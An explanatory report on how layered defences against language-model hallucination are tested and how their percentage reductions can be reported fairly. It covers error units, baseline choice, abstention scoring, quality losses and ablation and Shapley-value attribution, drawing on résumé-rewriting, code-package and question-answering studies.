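# Testing layered hallucination defences across models and temperatures, and reporting the reductions fairly

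## Hallucination defences and how their effect is measured

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. This procedure does not guarantee truth, and models regularly write fluent sentences that are false or unsupported by their source material. Researchers call this hallucination. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term for content that is factually incorrect, self-contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis.

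Developers who build products on language models try to keep hallucinations from reaching users. They write rules into the prompt, give the model documents to work from, run its output through a filter, or have a second model review it. Each of these measures is a defence layer. The developers then count hallucinations with and without the layers and report the percentage reduction.

To run the experiment behind that percentage, experimenters choose a task, a set of inputs, a model and a temperature (a setting explained below). They also choose which defence layers to turn on, and that set of layers is the configuration. A cell is one combination of model, temperature and configuration. The baseline is the system that the defended one has to beat. A detector, which can be a rule, another model or a person, counts errors in the outputs, using some chosen unit. In an ablation, the experimenters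 switch components on and off to find out what each contributes.

A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the temperature setting affects which word is chosen. At temperature 0 the system takes the most probable word, so repeated runs give similar answers. At higher temperatures it picks less probable words more often, so the same prompt can produce a sound answer on one run and a hallucination on the next. Some defences use this variation. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that runs the same prompt several times at a moderate temperature, such as 0.5, and keeps the most frequent answer. The hope is that a well-grounded answer will recur and hallucinations will be outliers.

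### Errors against a source and errors against the world

Suppose a candidate's résumé mentions only Google's cloud services, and a rewriting tool adds that she also worked with Amazon's. The addition is a hallucination even if it is true, because nothing in the résumé supports it.

The term "hallucination" is older than chatbots. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), it first described machine translations that departed from the source text. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the input document does not support, even if the passage is true. A model makes a different kind of error when it answers a question from memory, without a source document, and gets the fact wrong.

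*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, distinguishes faithfulness from factuality by the evidence used to judge a statement. The evidence may be a source that comes with the input, material that the system retrieved, or knowledge of the world at a given date. Any of these can support a statement, contradict it or leave it undetermined. A statement is faithful if the source or the retrieved material supports it, and factual if it agrees with the world. A statement can therefore be true but unsupported, or faithful to a mistaken source.

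Papers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations differently, so two papers can count different things under the same label. An older convention, which *A Unified Definition* also describes, calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it cannot be verified from the source. In *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, intrinsic errors are inconsistent with the input and extrinsic errors are inconsistent with the model's training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) takes this newer sense of "intrinsic" to cover anything not supported by the information supplied at the time of the request. The invented Amazon experience is intrinsic on that reading but extrinsic under the older convention.

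To detect errors relative to a source, an experimenter needs the source and a careful comparison of the model's output with it. Detecting errors about the world requires some outside authority. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses a grading model with web access for this.

### Where a defence acts

A layer can act before or after the model writes. Prompt rules act before, and one prompt can combine several. An example in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation* requests a summary with three bullet points, only verifiable data from the source, and no speculation. Retrieval also acts before, by giving the model relevant documents. Filters, reviewing models and human reviewers act on finished text, which they can correct, block or send back for another try. *Multi-Layered Framework for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, which draws on experience in financial technology, has a similar scheme with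 three stages: input control, generation from evidence, and verification of the response.

How a layer's effect can be measured depends on the layer's position in the pipeline. A prompt rule changes what the model writes in the first place, so the experimenter has to generate a separate batch without the rule for comparison. A reviewer corrects an existing output, so the same output can be compared before and after correction. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026) used both kinds of comparison in one experiment on résumé rewriting. It compared the same 60 outputs before and after human correction, and findings fell from 6.88 to 2.82 per output. For the prompt rules, it compared 60 outputs written under the rules with 60 others written without them.

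A prompt rule works only to the extent that the model follows it. A filter does not depend on the model following instructions, but it catches only what its rules describe.

### What the detector counts

Experimenters commonly measure hallucinations in one of three ways. They count the responses that contain at least one error, calculate the share of all claims that are wrong, or count every separate finding as an incident. They usually divide the incident count by the number of outputs.

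The same outputs can have very different error rates depending on whether one counts claims or responses. In 2025 OpenAI published both rates for ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. Its o3 model got 12.7% of claims wrong, and 22.0% of its responses had at least one major wrong claim. For the newer gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The newer model's error rate was 65% lower by claims and 78% lower by responses.

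The claim-level and response-level error rates cannot be worked out from each other, so a reader who wants both needs the experimenter to publish both. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* explains that response-level rates are generally higher because most responses contain many claims. If each of *n* claims were wrong independently with probability *p*, the share of responses with at least one wrong claim would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The o3 responses averaged 7.7 correct claims, so *n* is about 8.8, and the formula gives roughly 70%, but OpenAI measured 22.0%. The gap arises partly because the response figure includes only major errors, and presumably also because errors cluster in a few responses.

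The size of the reduction from Takano's prompt rules depends heavily on the measure used. The rules cut findings per output from 6.80 to 0.92, a fall of 86%, but cut the share of outputs with any finding from 96.7% to 50.0%, a fall of about half. A vendor would probably quote the 86% reduction, but the share of outputs with any finding is more useful to a candidate sending a single résumé.

Tests that use questions with a single short answer also need to record abstentions, where the model declines to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini on such questions. The two models gave almost the same share of right answers (22% and 24%), but gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong ones (26% against 75%) because it abstained on 52% of the questions and o4-mini on 1%.

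Measured error rates also depend on the choice of inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives response-level error rates on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. The company warns that it expects these rates to be much higher than those in ordinary use. Hard inputs are sensible for comparing two systems, since easy ones produce too few errors to compare, but the absolute rates then apply only to the hard inputs.

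Belikova and Rykov conclude that hallucination is a property of a whole measured situation (input, output, evidence and unit), not of a model alone. Scores from two benchmarks are comparable only if their targets, units, labels, metrics and inputs are similar enough. A percentage reduction has the same limits and also depends on its baseline.

### The résumé experiments

Grounded Optimization is a hallucination defence for software that rewrites résumés to suit a job advertisement and score well in employers' screening systems. Its developers published it in July 2026, with tests that varied the layers, the model and the temperature. The tests used 25 synthetic résumés from 14 industries, listing 42 roles in total, and five job descriptions written to induce errors.

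The inducement can lead models to invent experience. Given a job advertisement that called for several cloud vendors, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini added seven Microsoft Azure terms and four Amazon AWS terms when rewriting the role of an engineer who had used only Google's cloud. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote that a bank analyst had used vector databases for semantic search in a job held from 2017 to 2019, although the developers date that practice to 2022.

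The defence has five layers:

- L1, release-date constraints. Fixed rules build a timeline from the dates in the résumé and combine it with the release years of technologies. LangChain, a programming library from 2022, may not appear in a role that ended earlier.
- L2, a cloud-vendor filter. It searches the rewritten text against a list of 257 services. A vendor counts as present if one of its distinctive keywords appears, or at least two of its services. If the rewrite brings in a vendor foreign to the original role, the filter restores the old text.
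- L3, a bullet-count check. If roles or bullet points have gone missing, the system asks the model again and states the exact numbers it wants. After three failed attempts it fills the gaps from the original résumé.
- L4, prompt rules that tell the model to stay with what the résumé contains.
- L5, a reviewing model that checks whether the rewrite preserved the candidate's content.

L1 and L4 shape what the model writes, and the other three work on its output. The full system also leaves older roles unchanged once it has covered the most recent seven years of experience, so the model cannot embellish them.

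Four rule-based detectors count hallucinations. H1 detects anachronisms, H2 foreign cloud terms, H3 lost bullet points, and H4 changed job titles or companies. These are mostly errors relative to a source, the candidate's own résumé. H1 is a mixed case because it needs both dates from the résumé and release years from outside it. The developers disclose that H2 uses the same detection code as the L2 filter.

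The first of three experiments was an ablation that tested six configurations on one model at temperature 0. The second compared the baseline with the full defence on three models. The third made the same comparison on GPT-4.1-nano at four temperatures. The table gives the incident counts for the third experiment, and each row covers 25 résumés.

| Temperature | Configuration | H1 anachronism | H2 foreign cloud terms | H3 lost bullets | H4 changed title or company | Incidents per résumé |
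|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 7 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 2.48 |
| 0 | Full defence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | Baseline | 7 | 45 | 0 | 1 | 2.12 |
| 0.3 | Full defence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | Baseline | 8 | 34 | 0 | 1 | 1.72 |
| 0.7 | Full defence | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | Baseline | 8 | 36 | 0 | 1 | 1.80 |
| 1.0 | Full defence | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.24 |

Foreign cloud terms make up 79% to 89% of the incidents in every baseline row, so the totals mostly follow that one column. H3 found no incidents, with or without the defence. The developers think most of the remaining H4 incidents are probably false alarms over small rewordings of job titles.

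The results count hallucination incidents, not affected résumés, and the incidents are unevenly spread. At temperature 0, the baseline mean is 2.48 incidents per résumé with a standard deviation of 3.84, because many résumés had none and a few had many. With the defence on, the choice between counting incidents and counting affected résumés matters less. At temperature 1.0, the mean of 0.24 represents six incidents, and the published standard deviation of 0.43 is consistent with one incident in each of six résumés, or about a quarter of the set.

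The developers' headline result is that undefended systems produced 2.48–5.36 detected hallucinations per résumé, and that the rate fell to 0.04–0.24 with the defence. The lowest rate, 0.04, is one detected hallucination in 25 résumés. For anachronisms alone, they report reductions of 50–95%.

The drop is large on any reading, but interpreting it requires knowing what the undefended system had in its prompt and whether anyone would have shipped that system. It also requires knowing which layers produced the drop, and only the first experiment separated the layers, on one model and at one temperature. Other open questions are how much of the drop would be confirmed by a detector that shared no code with the filter, how many errors all four rules missed, and whether the defended résumés still served the candidate as well. A second run at temperature 1.0 might find one anachronism, or nine,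 instead of four. It is also unclear which undefended figure should be compared with which defended one. The undefended range, 2.48–5.36, comes from the comparison of three models, but three of the four baselines in the table lie below it. One of those three is the 1.80 at temperature 1.0, the setting where the defended rate reached 0.24.

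## Choosing the baseline and counting what the defence costs

A percentage reduction compares the defended system's error rate with a baseline system's. A developer can make the reduction larger by choosing a baseline that makes unusually many errors, or by having the defended system do less work. A fair test therefore needs a baseline that someone might really use, and a count of the useful output that remains once the defence is on.

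### Four baselines

The simplest baseline is the same model doing the same task with no defence. It shows whether the errors occur and whether the defence reduces them. Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) used this baseline in all three résumé experiments in *Grounded Optimization*. With GPT-4.1-nano at temperature 0, detected incidents fell from 62 to 3, a reduction of 95%.

Few developers would ship a résumé tool without at least telling the model not to invent things, so a more demanding baseline is the simplest sensible defence, usually one well-written prompt. Comparing the full defence with this baseline shows whether the other layers are worth building. Such a prompt can be hard to beat. Takano's prompt rules alone cut findings per output by 86%, and in the one setting where Indukuri and Agrawal tried their prompt rules alone, the detectors found nothing. Their full defence had three incidents,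 so it shows no reduction against that baseline.

Many defences also call the model several times, to draft, review and retry. Extra calls can improve results however they are used, so a third baseline gives a simpler system the same number of calls. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a defence that asks a model the same question twice, has the model judge whether the two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. This takes three calls instead of the undefended model's one, and they did not adjust for the extra calls. An equal-calls baseline might draw three answers and keep the majority one. If it made as few errors as the defence, the improvement would be due to the extra calls rather than the consistency check.

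The last baseline is whatever the user has now, such as an older version, a rival product, or a person working in a text editor. Comparing against it shows whether switching is worthwhile. The result applies only to users with the same setup, but it is often the one a buyer needs.

An experimenter who already has an undefended batch can add the good-prompt baseline by generating only one more batch, and so has little excuse for leaving it out.

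### How inputs, prompts and settings raise the baseline

Of the five job descriptions in the résumé tests, three each centre on one cloud platform (Google's cloud, AWS or Azure), one asks for both AWS and Azure, and one describes a generic senior role and names no platform. The aim was to induce errors, and the tests did so. Of the 62 undefended incidents at temperature 0, 55 were foreign cloud terms.

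If ordinary job advertisements had led to a fifth as many of these, 11 instead of 55, and nothing else had changed, the baseline would have been 18 incidents. With the same 3 incidents remaining, the reduction would have been 83%. The defended system would have been as good as before, but it would have prevented 15 incidents instead of 59.

A weak or awkward prompt can have the same effect. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) asked 16 code-writing models which packages a piece of code needs. A package is a bundle of reusable code that programmers download from a public repository, and the researchers counted a name as a hallucination if the repository had no such package. Their instructions required the answer to begin with a package name, so a model shown code that needed no package could not say so without breaking the instructions. This may explain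 some of the invented names.

The models also sometimes wrote installation commands without being asked, which gives a rough check on the instruction's effect. CodeLlama 7B invented 16% of the Python package names in those commands, compared with 26% overall. GPT-4 Turbo's two rates were almost the same, and the smallest DeepSeek model did worse in its unprompted commands. The instruction may have raised the baseline for some models, but the evidence is mixed.

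Differences in set-up can change the measured hallucination rate a great deal, even when the model has the same name. An earlier test by Bar Lanyado found that GPT-3.5 invented 24.2% of the packages it recommended, while Spracklen and colleagues measured 5.76%. Lowering the rate to 2% could therefore be reported as a 92% reduction from the first figure or a 65% reduction from the second.

A high temperature can also inflate a baseline. Spracklen and colleagues varied the temperature on four models, using Python tasks. The GPT models invented slightly more packages as it rose from 0 to 1, and far more between 1 and their maximum of 2, where the rate reached 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.9% for GPT-4. The open models allow temperatures up to 5, and at that setting they invented more packages than they named correctly. Most systems run at 0.7 to 1. With GPT-3.5 at temperature 2 as the baseline, turning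 the temperature back down would count as a defence with a reduction of about 80%.

Low temperature does not solve the problem, however. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same invented name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. When the researchers restricted the models to their more probable words, the rate of invented packages rose slightly on average.

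### The defence that does nothing

A tool that returned every résumé unchanged would be useless to a candidate who wanted a tailored one, but it would score 0.00 incidents per résumé, better than the full defence's 0.12. The four detectors in the résumé study check for things that rewriting adds, drops or alters, so they would find no hallucinations. OpenAI uses a chatbot that answers every question with "I don't know" as a standard example of a model that makes no errors. Similarly, a coding assistant that recommended the same famous package for every task would never invent one.

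A defence can reduce wrong answers by withholding some of its answers, which is much harder to notice than withholding all of them. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 70 correctly and 30 wrongly, and a defence tosses a coin for each answer to decide whether to withhold it. That leaves roughly 35 correct answers, 15 wrong ones and 50 withheld. Wrong answers have fallen by about 50%, even though the coin toss doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct.

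The coin has not changed the error rate among the answers that users receive, which is still 30%. A defence that can recognise errors lowers that rate, so the rate is worth reporting. But it can also be gamed, because a system that answers only the question it is surest of has an error rate of zero if it gets that question right.

The remedy is to report the error rate together with the share of questions answered, or to publish the counts of correct, wrong and withheld outputs. If *C*, *X* and *W* are the shares of each, adding up to 1, then the share answered is *C* + *X* and the error rate among answers is *X* / (*C* + *X*). A reader can work out these two rates from the three shares, or the reverse. If the defence has an adjustable threshold, the experimenter can report these figures at several settings and compare defences at the same share answered.

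Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, published such counts for several small open models on trivia questions with known answers. They compared three ways of getting a model to decline when it is unsure:

- Knowledge probing retrains the model to decline questions that it used to get wrong.
- Self-consistency draws several answers and declines if they disagree.
- VeriFY, their own method, trains the model to answer, ask itself a checking question, answer the original question again, and decline if its two answers conflict.

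The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-3B, with VeriFY in its minimal masking variant, one of three. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| System | Correct | Wrong | Withheld | Fall in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 55.5% | 40.5% | 4.0% | n/a |
| Knowledge probing | 33.5% | 5.7% | 60.8% | 86% |
| Self-consistency | 14.8% | 1.7% | 83.4% | 96% |
| VeriFY | 50.0% | 13.7% | 36.3% | 66% |

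Self-consistency has by far the best result in the last column, but it achieved this by declining five questions in six, which removed slightly more correct answers (40.7 points) than wrong ones (38.8 points). It still did better than the coin, because the error rate among its answers fell from 42% to 10%. VeriFY removed fewer wrong answers but lost only 5.5 points of correct ones.

The number of correct answers lost also depends on the model. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, self-consistency cut wrong answers from 22.0% to 11.3%, while correct answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.0%. Altinisik and colleagues noticed that the smaller Qwen and Llama models often failed to judge properly whether their own answers agreed.

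They also classed each abstention as needless if the undefended model had answered the question correctly, and as appropriate otherwise. By this measure, almost half of Qwen2.5-3B's abstentions under self-consistency were needless. The measure counts the undefended model's lucky guesses as knowledge, so it probably overstates the number of needless abstentions a little. It needs only the baseline outputs, which the experimenter already has.

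### Whether an abstention counts as a success

The case for rewarding abstention is that most tests favour guessing. Under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" earns zero, while a guess with any chance of being right earns more than zero on average. OpenAI examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. On such tests, adding a defence that withholds uncertain answers lowers the headline score. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, for example, reduced both errors and accuracy on 4,326 short factual questions in all four models they tried (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5).

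Their proposed fix is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Answering is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence when the penalty is 1, above 75% when it is 3, and above 90% when it is 9. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) has prompts with a penalty of 100, which raises the threshold to 99%. Its no-penalty prompts also offer "I don't know" as an option, which is a sensible precaution because the conditions then differ in the penalty and not in whether the model may decline.

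The Qwen2.5-3B results can be scored the same way, as *C* − *LX* in percentage points. The models in that experiment were not told about any penalty, so these scores rate the answers they gave and do not predict how they would answer if told about one.

| System | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | **55.5** | 15.0 | −66.0 | −309.0 |
| Knowledge probing | 33.5 | 27.8 | **16.4** | −17.8 |
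| Self-consistency | 14.8 | 13.1 | 9.7 | −0.5 |
| VeriFY | 50.0 | **36.3** | 8.9 | −73.3 |
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

A different system scores best at each penalty, so no defence is best overall. At the highest penalty, the best system is the one that does nothing. Readers can calculate a defence's break-even penalty by dividing the loss in correct answers by the fall in wrong ones. It is about 0.2 for VeriFY, so that defence is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good. For self-consistency, it is about 1.05.

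Larger models can also score worse than a system that always declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues found that at penalties of 3 and 9, all four of their undefended models, which newer models have since replaced, scored below zero, so always declining would have beaten them. With the scoring rule stated in the question, the defended versions beat the undefended ones at every penalty, including zero, where the researchers had the defence pick the better of its two answers instead of declining.

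However, there are good reasons not to count every abstention as a success. The harm an error does depends on what the model is used for. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym expansion with a made-up capacity limit for a lift, and no single penalty suits both. OpenAI also concedes that correct, wrong and "I don't know" form a "false trichotomy", because some errors are more serious than others and a model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a clarifying question.

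Most importantly, whether a model should decline depends on the question. *I-CALM* (2026) distinguishes research on questions that nobody could answer from the information given, where abstaining is correct, from research on questions with a checkable answer that the model may or may not know. A chatbot that knows the answer to a question of the second kind but declines to give it has failed its user, even if it has misled nobody.

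Developers can also largely choose how often a model declines to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" during training directly shifts the balance between accuracy and fewer hallucinations. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. A developer can therefore produce an impressive reduction by raising that reward. The safest approach is to report abstentions as a third outcome, neither correct nor wrong, and let readers apply the penalty that fits their own use.

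### When the answers get worse

A defence can also make a model's answers worse without causing it to withhold any. Counting withheld outputs will not reveal this, so the experimenter needs a separate measure of quality. In programming, an obvious measure is whether the code passes its tests.

Spracklen and colleagues used language models to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, which contained 2.23 million package names. Of these, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist. This is a security problem because an attacker can register an invented name and fill the package with malicious code. The researchers chose their models from a January 2024 leaderboard, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder. All are now several generations old, so the rates should not be applied to current coding tools.

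The researchers tested their defences on two of the open models. For retrieval, they looked up short descriptions of real packages and added the five most relevant ones to the prompt. For self-refinement, they asked the model whether each package it had named was valid. If it rejected any, they had it try again without them, up to five times. For fine-tuning, they retrained the model on earlier answers with the invented names removed. The ensemble combined all three.

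| Defence | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, invented packages | CodeLlama 7B, invented packages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-refinement | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| Ensemble | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Fine-tuning cut DeepSeek's hallucination rate by 83%. It also cut the share of problems DeepSeek solved on HumanEval, a standard programming test, from 51.4% to 25.3%. CodeLlama's share fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. The abstract describes the defences as "maintaining code quality", which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek solving about half as many problems as before. The body of the article does call the decrease significant. It recommends retrieval and self-refinement as alternatives in the meantime, but reports no quality scores for either, or for the ensemble.

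The 83% reduction is also much smaller when measured against a different baseline. GPT-4 Turbo, with no defence, invented 3.59% of its Python packages, and the GPT models also led the code-quality leaderboard. A developer who could have used GPT-4 Turbo at the time would have got a rate about a quarter lower from the fine-tuned DeepSeek, but much weaker code.

Self-refinement would need a baseline that makes the same number of model calls. It barely helped CodeLlama, which tended to accept almost any package name as valid, and it cut DeepSeek's hallucination rate by 19%. However, 39% of invented names never reappeared when the researchers repeated the prompt, so some of DeepSeek's reduction may come from asking again rather than from the validity check, although a new answer can also contain a new invented name.

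Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, found a similar trade-off without retraining. They had a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, explain the task in its own words before writing the code. In a hand-checked sample, the share of programs with a hallucination fell from 26.1% to 13.9%, but the share of all 164 problems solved also fell, from 61.6% to 54.3%. The model failed seventeen problems it had previously solved, and its original code for all seventeen had been free of hallucinations. The totals imply that it newly solved only five. Asking the model to reason step by step gave much the same pattern.

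Hallucinations can fall while failures rise because Liu and colleagues count only direct conflicts with the request, the surrounding code or known facts as hallucinations. They class a mistake in the program's logic as an error but not a hallucination. In their main sample of 3,120 programs, 899 had errors but no hallucinations. A defence can therefore replace hallucinations with other errors and still show a reduction in hallucinations. They attribute the losses to the small model's weak reasoning, so a stronger model may not be affected in the same way.

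A defence can avoid this trade-off. Liu and colleagues gave the same model relevant pieces of existing project code for tasks that depended on it. Supplying this missing information reduced the share of programs with hallucinations from 43.1% to 20.1% and raised the share of problems solved from 14.8% to 26.5%.

### What the résumé study leaves uncounted

The résumé defence returns the original text when the cloud filter fires, when retries fail and when a role is too old to rewrite. Each of these prevents errors but can leave the candidate with the text they started with. After the filter restores a role, the system asks the model to try again, so some of those roles may still be rewritten.

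Indukuri and Agrawal do not report how many of the 42 roles came back unchanged. In one of their examples, the system rewrote the résumé of a software intern with three months' experience for a machine-learning job on Google's cloud. All three undefended models added cloud experience the intern did not have, and the defence correctly removed it. But if the defence also removed additions from many other roles, and the retries did not produce usable rewrites, then part of the fall in errors came from leaving those roles unchanged.

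For GPT-4.1-nano at temperature 0, this was probably a small part, since the prompt rules alone left no detected cloud terms to revert. For GPT-4o-mini, foreign-cloud incidents fell from 106 in the undefended rewrites to none in the defended ones, but the size of the part is unknown because the results do not separate clean rewrites from restored originals.

The paper doesn't report a usefulness score either, although the system computes something close to one. It rates each résumé against the job description before and after rewriting, and repeats the process up to five times if the rating has not risen enough. Publishing those ratings would help, but they could not establish that the rewrites are useful, because a rating may well rise when a model adds the keywords that the filter is meant to remove. A better measure would include only the requirements that the original résumé supports,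 and would be based on whether the new version makes them easier to find. Recruiters could also rate the rewrites without knowing which system produced them.

Indukuri and Agrawal report a total of 680 model calls for 16 experimental conditions, or about 42 per condition. They do not break the total down by configuration or include a baseline with an equal number of calls. The natural baseline would give the prompt-only system as many attempts as the full defence uses and have the model choose the most faithful. That test would require new runs. Counting the roles that came back unchanged should require only comparing each output with its original, if the saved data include both texts.

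## Separating the contributions of the layers

A developer who knows that five layers together cut detected errors from 62 to 3 still doesn't know which layers to keep, and each one takes time or other resources. *Melo* (2026) describes a commercial music recommendation agent whose defence layers add about 2.5 seconds to the median running time of one processing stage and 1.8 seconds to that of another. A layer isn't worth such a delay if it catches only errors that the others would have caught.

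Logs alone will not identify which layer is responsible for a reduction in hallucinations. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) describes a pipeline of eight agents, each of which works on the previous one's output. Its developers had log evidence about three of the eight, but they concede that only an ablation could show what would have happened without a given agent. Similarly, a filter's log records how often the filter fired, but not whether a later reviewer would have caught the same errors.

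### Six designs

Let e(*S*) be the number of errors the detector counts when only the layers in *S* are on, so e(none) is the baseline and e(all) is the fully defended system. Every design measures a layer by the errors it removes, but the designs differ in which other layers are on. The table gives the number of cells each design needs to test five layers on one model at one temperature.

| Design | Effect of layer *i* | Cells | Decision it serves |
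|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to nothing | e(none) − e(*i*) | 6 | Which layer to build first |
| Remove one from the full stack | e(all but *i*) − e(all) | 6 | Which layer to drop |
| Add cumulatively | e(layers already on) − e(those plus *i*) | 6 | Whether the latest addition was worthwhile |
| Full factorial | e(*S*) − e(*S* plus *i*), averaged equally over every set *S* without *i* | 32 | Which combination to use |
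| Fractional factorial | Mean of the tested cells without *i*, minus the mean of those with *i* | 16 or 8 | Which layers deserve a fuller test |
| Shapley value | e(*S*) − e(*S* plus *i*), averaged over every order of adding the layers | 32 | How to divide the credit |

The cumulative design is common because it follows the way people build software. *Melo* applied it in reverse, replaying the same queries with the full defence, without the third layer, without the second and third, and with no defence at all. Removing the second layer, a set of prompt rules on how to weigh evidence from the music catalogue, raised the rate of misidentified items by 2.6 percentage points. Because the third layer was already off, this increase shows the effect of the prompt rules only in a system without that layer. *Melo* did not measure their effect in the full system.

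An interaction between two layers is the difference between what they remove together and the sum of what each removes alone. In error counts, this is e(*i*) + e(*j*) − e(none) − e(*i* and *j*). A negative value means that the pair removes less than the sum, and a positive value means that each layer removes more errors when the other is present. Each of the six-cell designs lacks one of the four cells this formula needs. For instance, adding a single layer to no defences leaves out the pair, and adding layers cumulatively leaves out the later layer alone.

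Cells that differ only in a filter can share one batch of saved outputs, so they take little extra compute. This stops working if the filter triggers a retry, because each retry needs a new model call.

### Two layers that catch the same errors

Suppose an undefended system makes 100 errors, and layers A and B each catch the same 80. The system then makes 20 errors with either layer or both. Testing each layer alone credits each with 80, a total of 160, which is more errors than the system made. Removing each layer in turn from the pair credits each with 0. A cumulative test, which adds the layers one at a time, credits whichever layer comes first with 80 and the other with 0.

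The Shapley value, from game theory, averages a layer's contribution over all the orders in which the layers can be added. A removes 80 errors if it comes first and none if it comes second, so its value is 40, and so is B's. With *n* layers, the comparison that adds a layer to a given set of *s* others has the weight *s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)!/*n*!. *Compositional RL* (2026) explains this weight as the fraction of orders in which exactly those *s* layers come before the added layer. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total effect, interchangeable layers get equal shares, a layer that never changes a result gets nothing, and when two tests are added together, each layer's shares add too.

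The plain average from a full factorial is also 40 here, but it differs from the Shapley value once there are more than two layers. With five layers, the plain average gives each of a layer's 16 comparisons the same weight, while the Shapley value gives a fifth of the weight to adding the layer to nothing and another fifth to adding it to the other four.

All these numbers are correct, but they suit different decisions. A developer with no defence should use the 80, because her first layer will remove 80 errors. If she already runs both layers and wants a faster system, she should use the 0, which means she can drop either layer without adding errors. She can't drop both, though she could easily conclude that she can from a list in which each layer scores 0 on removal. The 40 is useful for dividing credit between the two teams that built the layers, but no change she could make to the system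 would add or remove 40 errors.

The next table compares this pair with three other pairs. Each pair starts from 100 errors, and its two layers are equally strong.

| How the two layers relate | Added to nothing | Removed from the pair | Shapley value | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both catch the same 80 errors | 80 | 0 | 40 | −80 |
| Each catches 80% of errors, independently of the other | 80 | 16 | 48 | −64 |
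| Each catches a different 40 errors | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| They catch 80 errors, but only when both are on | 0 | 80 | 40 | +80 |

The Shapley value is 40 in three of the four rows, even though dropping a layer is safe in the top row and removes the whole defence in the bottom row. Reports should therefore publish the interaction alongside the Shapley value. Layers that work independently also have a negative interaction, as in the second row, because whichever comes second has fewer errors left to catch. A negative interaction therefore does not prove that two layers catch the same errors.

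Zero credit on removal also occurs in real systems. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case where its reference method credited three roles with 3, 11 and 0, while removing one role at a time credited them with 0, 8 and 0. The first role lost its credit because the rest of the system could cover everything it had supplied.

*llmSHAP* (2025), which applies Shapley values to parts of a model's input, compares two ways of handling random variation between runs. Storing one output per configuration makes the shares add up exactly to the total, but makes the system look less random than it is. Repeated sampling gives steadier estimates, but the shares may no longer add up to the total.

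### What tests of combinations have found

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) reports a full factorial experiment on five components that developers often add to language-model agents. These components are not hallucination defences, but the published scores for all 32 combinations can be used to compare the designs on real data. The main test used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. The bare model scored 0.047 and the full system 0.210. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the published scores, and a positive number means that the component helps.

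| Component | Added to nothing | Removed from the full system | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.237 | +0.183 | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.052 | +0.068 | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.003 | 0.000 | +0.004 |
| Memory | +0.028 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.029 |

The designs lead to the same conclusion about tool use but different conclusions about memory. Memory helps the bare model but seems to harm the full system, so a developer who tested each component alone would have kept it.

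However, these smaller differences may well be noise. In the single run behind the table, adding memory to tool use lowered the score by 0.104. When Liu repeated those two configurations with ten random seeds, the average drop was 0.006. A factorial with one run per cell covers every combination but measures each one imprecisely, so an experimenter with a fixed budget may do better to repeat a few important cells.

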